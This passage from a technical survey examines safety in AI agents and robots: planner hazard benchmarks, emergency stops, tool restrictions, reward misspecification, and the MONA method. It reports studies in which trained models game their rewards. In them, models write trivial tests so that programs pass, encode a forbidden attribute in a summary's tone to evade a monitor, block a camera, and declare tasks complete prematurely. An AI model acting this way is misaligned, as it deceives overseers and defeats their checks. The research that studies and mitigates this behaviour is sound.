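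A language model that writes the plan does not reliably avoid such dangers either. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, gave 23 models tasks such as "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." Putting the knife on the table completes the task but leaves it within the child's reach, while putting it in a closed drawer is safe. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of 1,044 hard tasks, but 28 to 29% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 had the best safety record, but nearly a fifth of its workable plans were dangerous. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

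The benchmark shows how a program can check a plan exactly, by treating each danger as a condition attached to an action. For example, "place the knife on the table" adds one to a danger counter if a child is near the table. A plan counts as safe if the counter is still zero at the end. The check always gives the same answer for the same plan, but someone has to write a condition for every danger, and the program needs input data showing that a child is there.

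Designers can avoid this work by having a model judge the command from the camera image and the instruction. Chen and colleagues tried this in simulation with Qwen3-VL-32B, which could stop the robot before the dangerous part of the movement. Averaged over seven kinds of hazard, it caught 77% of dangerous tasks and wrongly stopped 10% of harmless ones. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but no threats to property, such as throwing away a wallet.

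Another approach is to write general rules in plain language and have a model apply them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) calls such a set of rules a constitution. Automatically amending one constitution raised its agreement with the paper's benchmark from 68.7% to 80.6%.

Translating a general rule into a precise one can also go wrong. In the safety system RoboGuard, a language model turns general principles into logical formulas for the current room, and a program checks the plan against them. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the formula forbade switching the oven off when it should have forbidden switching it on. The program enforced this formula correctly and approved a plan that left the oven running with its door open.

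The RuleGraph system keeps the rules in ordinary language and checks the plan several times. It first splits the instruction into parts and drops the dangerous ones. It then writes a separate plan for each relevant rule and merges the plans step by step, with a judge checking every version. The judge doesn't receive the planner's explanation of why a plan is safe, so a persuasive explanation can't affect the verdict.

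The table gives results for 97 long instructions, most of which mix harmless steps with a dangerous one. SafePlan, another existing system, first screens the whole instruction.

| Method | Dangerous result (%) | Handled correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 0 |
| RoboGuard | 9.3 | 16.5 |
| SafePlan | 5.2 | 19.6 |
| RuleGraph, one plan for all rules | 2.1 | 67.0 |
| RuleGraph | 0 | 83.5 |

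RoboGuard and SafePlan scored low in the last column mainly because they accept or reject an instruction as a whole. RuleGraph also completed all 40 instructions in a separate test with no danger. A system with a true failure rate of about 3% could still show zero failures in 97 attempts, and those attempts tested only the plan, not whether a robot would carry it out as written.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) investigates a more direct link between the levels. A learned critic receives a rule in words, the robot's observation and the proposed motor action, and estimates whether the action obeys the rule. If the critic predicts a violation, a second policy trained for safety takes over. This could catch a robot whose movements depart from a safe plan, although the critic still has to recognise the things a rule mentions, such as a knife and a child.

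### Where an emergency stop has to act

An emergency stop is useful only if it takes effect while the robot is still carrying out an earlier decision. If the button only sends a message to the policy, the robot keeps going until the policy makes its next decision. The table shows the longest delay for a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The policy and controller rates are those of the arm Huang and colleagues used.

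| What receives the stop signal | Longest delay | Distance before braking starts |
|---|---|---|
| Upper policy that finishes a 30-second option | 30 s | 30 m |
| Policy that finishes a one-second action chunk | 1 s | 1 m |
| Policy that chooses 15 times per second | 0.07 s | 7 cm |
| Motor controller that runs 1,000 times per second | 0.001 s | 1 mm |

The stop therefore has to act below the level at which the agent commits to a behaviour. It also has to replace the controller's current target, because otherwise the controller would keep moving the robot towards it. Cutting the power can be dangerous, since an arm without brakes drops what it is holding and a humanoid falls over. The designer has to define a safe stop for each robot in advance.

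An upper model can add a slower stop that responds to the situation. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Nobody has to press a button, but the stop fails whenever the model does not detect the person. Google DeepMind (2026) tells users not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work, for example in healthcare or transport.

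Software agents need a stop below the level of the turn for the same reason. If an agent has started a program that deletes old files, interrupting the model's next response doesn't stop the program. The stop has to end every process the agent started and cancel any it scheduled for later.

### Permitted tools and command lines

The designer of the software agent that repairs the delivery-tracking program could give it four tools: search the code, read a file, edit a file in the project folder, and run the tests. A checker can then compare every request with a short list and reject an edit outside the folder. The agent has no tool for sending email or changing the payroll.

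A general command line has no list of permitted tools. The agent can run every program on the computer, plus any program it writes itself. Blocking the usual command for deleting files doesn't prevent deletion, because a three-line script can do the same. Unlike a list of forbidden commands, a list of permitted tools also blocks acts that nobody anticipated.

A short list of tools restricts an agent less than its length suggests if one of the tools can run code. The repair agent can write any program into a test file and then run the tests, so it can do most of what a command line would allow. Tools that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. The simulated robot of Taheri and colleagues had only nine skills, but two of them, opening things and switching them on, were enough to leave an oven running with its door open.

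Restricting the tools also lowers performance. Like the robot that has only ready-made skills, the agent gets stuck when a task needs something the designer didn't foresee. Coding agents with a plain shell now do very well. A designer who wants to keep the shell can set the limits in the operating system, which can block access to the network and to files outside the project, whichever command the agent uses.

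Like a filter on motor commands, these limits apply to every action but can't take its meaning into account. The operating system can block a write to the payroll folder, but if it permits edits to the delivery program, it allows both an edit that fixes the program and one that makes it send every parcel to the wrong address. Only a check that reads the code or tests what it does can distinguish the two edits.

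## Reward errors and human review at fine and coarse levels

Safety rules cover only the dangers that someone has written down. The agent learns everything else from its reward, and designers usually train on a proxy reward, which is easier to measure than what they want. Suppose the parcel robot's designer wants it to avoid disturbing people, but the reward subtracts a penalty only when a sensor measures a force above 50 newtons.

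Suppose it takes 45 newtons to push a person out of a robot's way. If the robot chooses its force in steps of 30 newtons, a push of 30 is too weak to move the person and a push of 60 incurs the penalty, so it learns to wait. If it chooses in steps of 1 newton, it can push with 49 and arrive sooner without the penalty. The reward has the same flaw in both cases, but the robot can exploit it only with the finer commands.

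### Finer control in simulated traffic

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained agents on the proxies and scored them on the true rewards. For five proxies, agents with larger networks earned lower true reward.

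In one traffic task, the policy sets the acceleration of a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true reward favours short commutes, and the proxy favours a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car before the highway, because merging slows down the more numerous cars already there. This raised the average speed but also the average commute time, since the stopped car never reached its destination.

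Pan and colleagues varied the detail of the actions by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. As they made the step smaller, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell, so a designer who monitored only the proxy would not have noticed the decline.

The test covered one environment and one network size, and the paper gives the result only as a graph. The test varied the precision of commands, not their duration or whether they specify a goal. The explanation is also uncertain. Pan and colleagues treat finer actions as extra optimization power, but an agent that used this power to exploit the proxy should have earned more proxy reward, and the agent in this test did not. Coarse steps may have ruled out some of the harmful policies by luck. They can rule out good policies just as easily. For example, a gripper that can only squeeze in steps of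 30 newtons can't hold an egg.

More detailed observations had a similar but weaker effect. In the pandemic task, more testing gave the agent more accurate information about infections. The agent's proxy reward stayed about the same, but its true reward, which also counted political cost, fell slightly.

Later studies of language models address related questions but do not repeat the test. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to navigate simulated phone screens. The model could click or declare the task complete, and its reward depended mainly on the last turn. Early in training, it began declaring tasks complete too soon, and its reward rose quickly. When the researchers kept mostly the click actions, the reward rose gradually and the model stopped taking this shortcut. This changed which actions the model had, but not their level of detail. *Hack-Verifiable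 Environments* (2026) tested five newer language models in text games and found that most exploited flaws more often as the tasks became harder, but it did not vary the level of detail of their actions either.

### Rewards for reaching subgoals

Designers often add rewards for intermediate steps, because an agent rewarded only at the end may never get there by chance. Suppose the parcel robot gets 0.1 each time it enters the lift lobby and 1 for delivering the parcel ten steps later. With γ = 0.99, entering the lobby and then delivering is worth about 1.0. Leaving and re-entering the lobby every two steps is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 5.0, so the robot never delivers the parcel.

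There is a safe way to add such rewards. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999, according to *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), that the best policy stays the same if the extra reward for a move from s to s′ has the form

γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where φ gives each state a fixed score. If the lobby scores 0.1 and every other place scores 0, entering earns 0.099 and leaving costs 0.1. Discounted by one step, the cost of leaving is also 0.099, so going in and out earns exactly nothing. This protects the original reward from the bonus, but it does not repair a flaw in the original reward.

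*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly an ordinary bonus can go wrong. Its example has three states: a waiting state with reward 0, a subgoal with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward. The agent returns from the goal to the waiting state, which takes a long time to leave.

Suppose the goal is worth 20 and leaving the waiting state takes 100 steps on average. A full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If a designer gives the subgoal a reward of 1 instead of −1, the cycle earns about 0.21 per step, but staying at the subgoal earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

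Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) describe a similar mistake in *Stop Summation*. They trained language models to solve mathematics problems, with a second network scoring each step of the reasoning. When they used the usual method of adding up the scores of future steps, the model learned to write thoughts about the problem without solving it. If three such thoughts score 0.9 each and an attempted solution scores −0.5, including the solution lowers the total from 2.7 to 2.2.

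Their remedy values an answer by its worst step, so the model gains nothing by adding more steps that score well. Models trained this way performed as well as models trained on checked final answers, in about 30% as many training steps, while training with the usual method collapsed at the start. Under the worst-step rule, a model can still benefit from stopping before a difficult step, and Cheng and colleagues also observed answers with only one step or none. Adding a 10% share of rewards for correct final answers reduced the problem further. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes models that pad their answers with correct but unnecessary steps.

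More detailed rewards do not always cause more cheating. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compared rewarding a program only if it passes every test with giving partial credit for each test passed. By the end of training, models cheated about equally often under both schemes. Cheating spread slightly later with partial credit, though the difference was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that honest attempts already earn some reward, so cheating gains less relative to the average. If one of eight attempts cheats and earns 1, it is 0.88 above the average when the others earn 0, but only 0.44 above when they earn 0.5.

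### Damage that a coarse state leaves out

A reward can distinguish two outcomes only if the state it uses distinguishes them. Suppose a delivery robot's state records which room the parcel is in, but not whether the vase in the corridor is broken. Driving round the vase takes 60 seconds and knocking it over takes 50. At a discount of 0.99 per second, a delivery reward of 1 is worth 0.55 for the careful trip and 0.61 for the careless one. The robot learns to break the vase, and no choice of rewards for the rooms can penalise this, because the final state is the same either way.

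*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose reward depends on visible clutter, so it hides things under the table. Pan and colleagues call such errors "scope" errors. One of their traffic proxies had this error because it measured speed only near the merge, and as the policy networks grew, the true reward dropped suddenly.

With a camera, the robot can detect the vase, but it still has no reason to avoid it because the vase doesn't affect the rewards. A learned state abstraction may even discard the vase for the same reason.

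The reward can use more detail than the policy does. A ceiling camera could detect broken objects during training even if the robot's state contains only room names. But the policy can learn to avoid a vase only if some part of the robot can detect it and someone thought to record breakages.

### Approving each step instead of rewarding the result

People can also judge an agent's actions directly, including any damage they cause that the reward leaves out. But if the agent is trained to maximize the sum of these judgements over time, it may choose one action to influence how people judge the next.

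Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to prevent this. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to high rewards later. MONA trains each action only on

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to give it without observing what the action leads to. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only because the overseer could tell in advance that each step was useful.

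In Marklund and colleagues' example, suppose people rate the three states by how promising they are. Compared with the waiting state, the subgoal scores 18.6 points higher and the goal 19.8 points higher. An agent that adds up these ratings over time stays at the subgoal, while one that uses them only to choose its next move goes on to the goal. This difference matters in practice because a standard method for learning rewards from human choices can learn exactly such ratings and treat them as rewards, as Marklund and colleagues prove.

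Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model was using tricks to pass. For example, when asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged.

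Suppose the grade for correct tests is worth 0.1, easy tests let the program earn 1, and thorough ones let it earn 0.6. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the totals are 1.1 for easy tests and 0.7 for thorough ones, so training favours the easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing only on the grade, which is 0.1 in both cases, so it favours neither. In ten runs of each method with the same grades, models trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on tests they had not written.

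In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "right" decision every time and the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore score at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary agent learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, so it scored above 0.4 while its penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

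The third setting was a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole, but a camera ended the episode after the first one. The agent could score twice by blocking the camera with a box. The table gives the share of runs with each behaviour. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) took the first two rows from the original data and added the third, where simple classifiers supplied the approval.

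| Training | Blocked the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agent in that row trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and it failed at nearly everything, so it had little chance to cheat.

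The overseer must also judge the action before seeing its results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The agent learned to influence that copy through the summary's tone, and nationality again affected the decisions.

MONA's main drawback is that it discourages good plans the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite as an example a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. They proposed MONA for agents whose plans people can no longer judge by their results, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

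### How long a step can be

In MONA, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could react to. A step is usually one turn for a software agent, and one chunk for a robot that executes a whole action chunk before its next observation. An option can also be one step if only the upper policy is learning.

MONA removes the incentive for plans that spread over several steps, but not for plans that fit within one. If the model had written the tests and the program in a single response, one reward would have covered both, and writing easy tests would again have increased it. Even with two steps, the model could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. This needs no preparation in the first step, so only a better check of the program can prevent it.

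Longer steps can contain more unwanted plans. The parcel robot can move only ten centimetres in a tenth of a second, but a 30-second option gives it time to push someone aside, apologise through its loudspeaker and still arrive on time.

Farquhar and colleagues measured a closely related effect by letting the agent optimise over several steps at once. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera, but also better at the task, especially when the approval was noisy. In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. When it needed more boxes, the horizon could be longer before it learned to cheat.

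In real tasks, nobody knows how long the shortest harmful plan is. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise keeping each step no longer than the overseer can judge accurately and too short for the agent to do unacceptable harm. Preventing harm may conflict with judging accurately, because a motor command is too short to do much damage but also too short for a person to judge.

### What a person can review

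The next table applies this to the two-minute delivery. The reading times assume one second per item.

| What the person reviews | Items | Reading time | What approval leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deliver the parcel" | 1 | 1 second | Everything about the trip |
| Rooms to pass through | 4 | 4 seconds | Speed, distance from people, force |
| Wheel speeds | 1,200 | 20 minutes | How the motors react to an obstacle |
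| Motor voltages | 120,000 | 33 hours | Little about the motors, but the purpose is unclear |

A ten-step plan is short enough for a person to read before the robot moves. But approving the step "go to room B" does not give the robot permission to push someone out of the way. The robot's motion may also depart from the stated subtask, as with robots that use a language model for high-level planning.

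A person reviewing the motion itself can't tell from a list of joint angles what the movement is for, and even a classifier trained on recorded movements often chose the wrong verb for a movement. A video is much easier to judge, but the person sees it only while the robot is moving or afterwards.

People can also correct a robot while it works. An instruction such as "Take the other cup" changes the subtask and leaves the movement to the lower layer, so the person doesn't need to know how to steer an arm. But such an instruction can't loosen a grip that is too tight. A person can correct the motion by pushing the arm aside or steering it by hand, but this may leave the arm somewhere the policy has no experience of. This happened in the obstacle tests with the Panda arm, where policies often failed after a safety filter had pushed the arm off its usual path. The filter was a program, but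 a push from a person could cause the same problem.

Judging small steps can reveal how the agent got its result. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) argues that a reward for the final answer cannot distinguish a model that derived the answer from one that guessed and checked, and suggests penalising the method too. The paper did not test this in training. Judging each step is not enough to prevent cheating. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary agents also received rewards for individual steps, and they cheated in all three settings. A step can also look harmless by itself. Pushing a box one square to the right is objectionable only because of the camera.

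Coarse review makes a plan's purpose easier to recognise. "Put a box in front of the camera, then push both boxes into the hole" would alarm a reviewer, while the same plan written as 20 single moves might not. This works only if the plan is complete and the agent follows it. A plan that lists only "move the first box" and "score" leaves out the fact that the box will block the camera.

A designer can have people approve the plan, let automatic filters limit the force and speed, and check a sample of recorded trips for everything else. If the robot pushes someone in one trip out of 50, a reviewer who watches 20 randomly chosen trips has a 33% chance of catching it. For a 95% chance, the reviewer has to watch 149 trips, which is about five hours of video. Software could first pick out the trips with the highest contact forces, but only if the robot recorded the forces.
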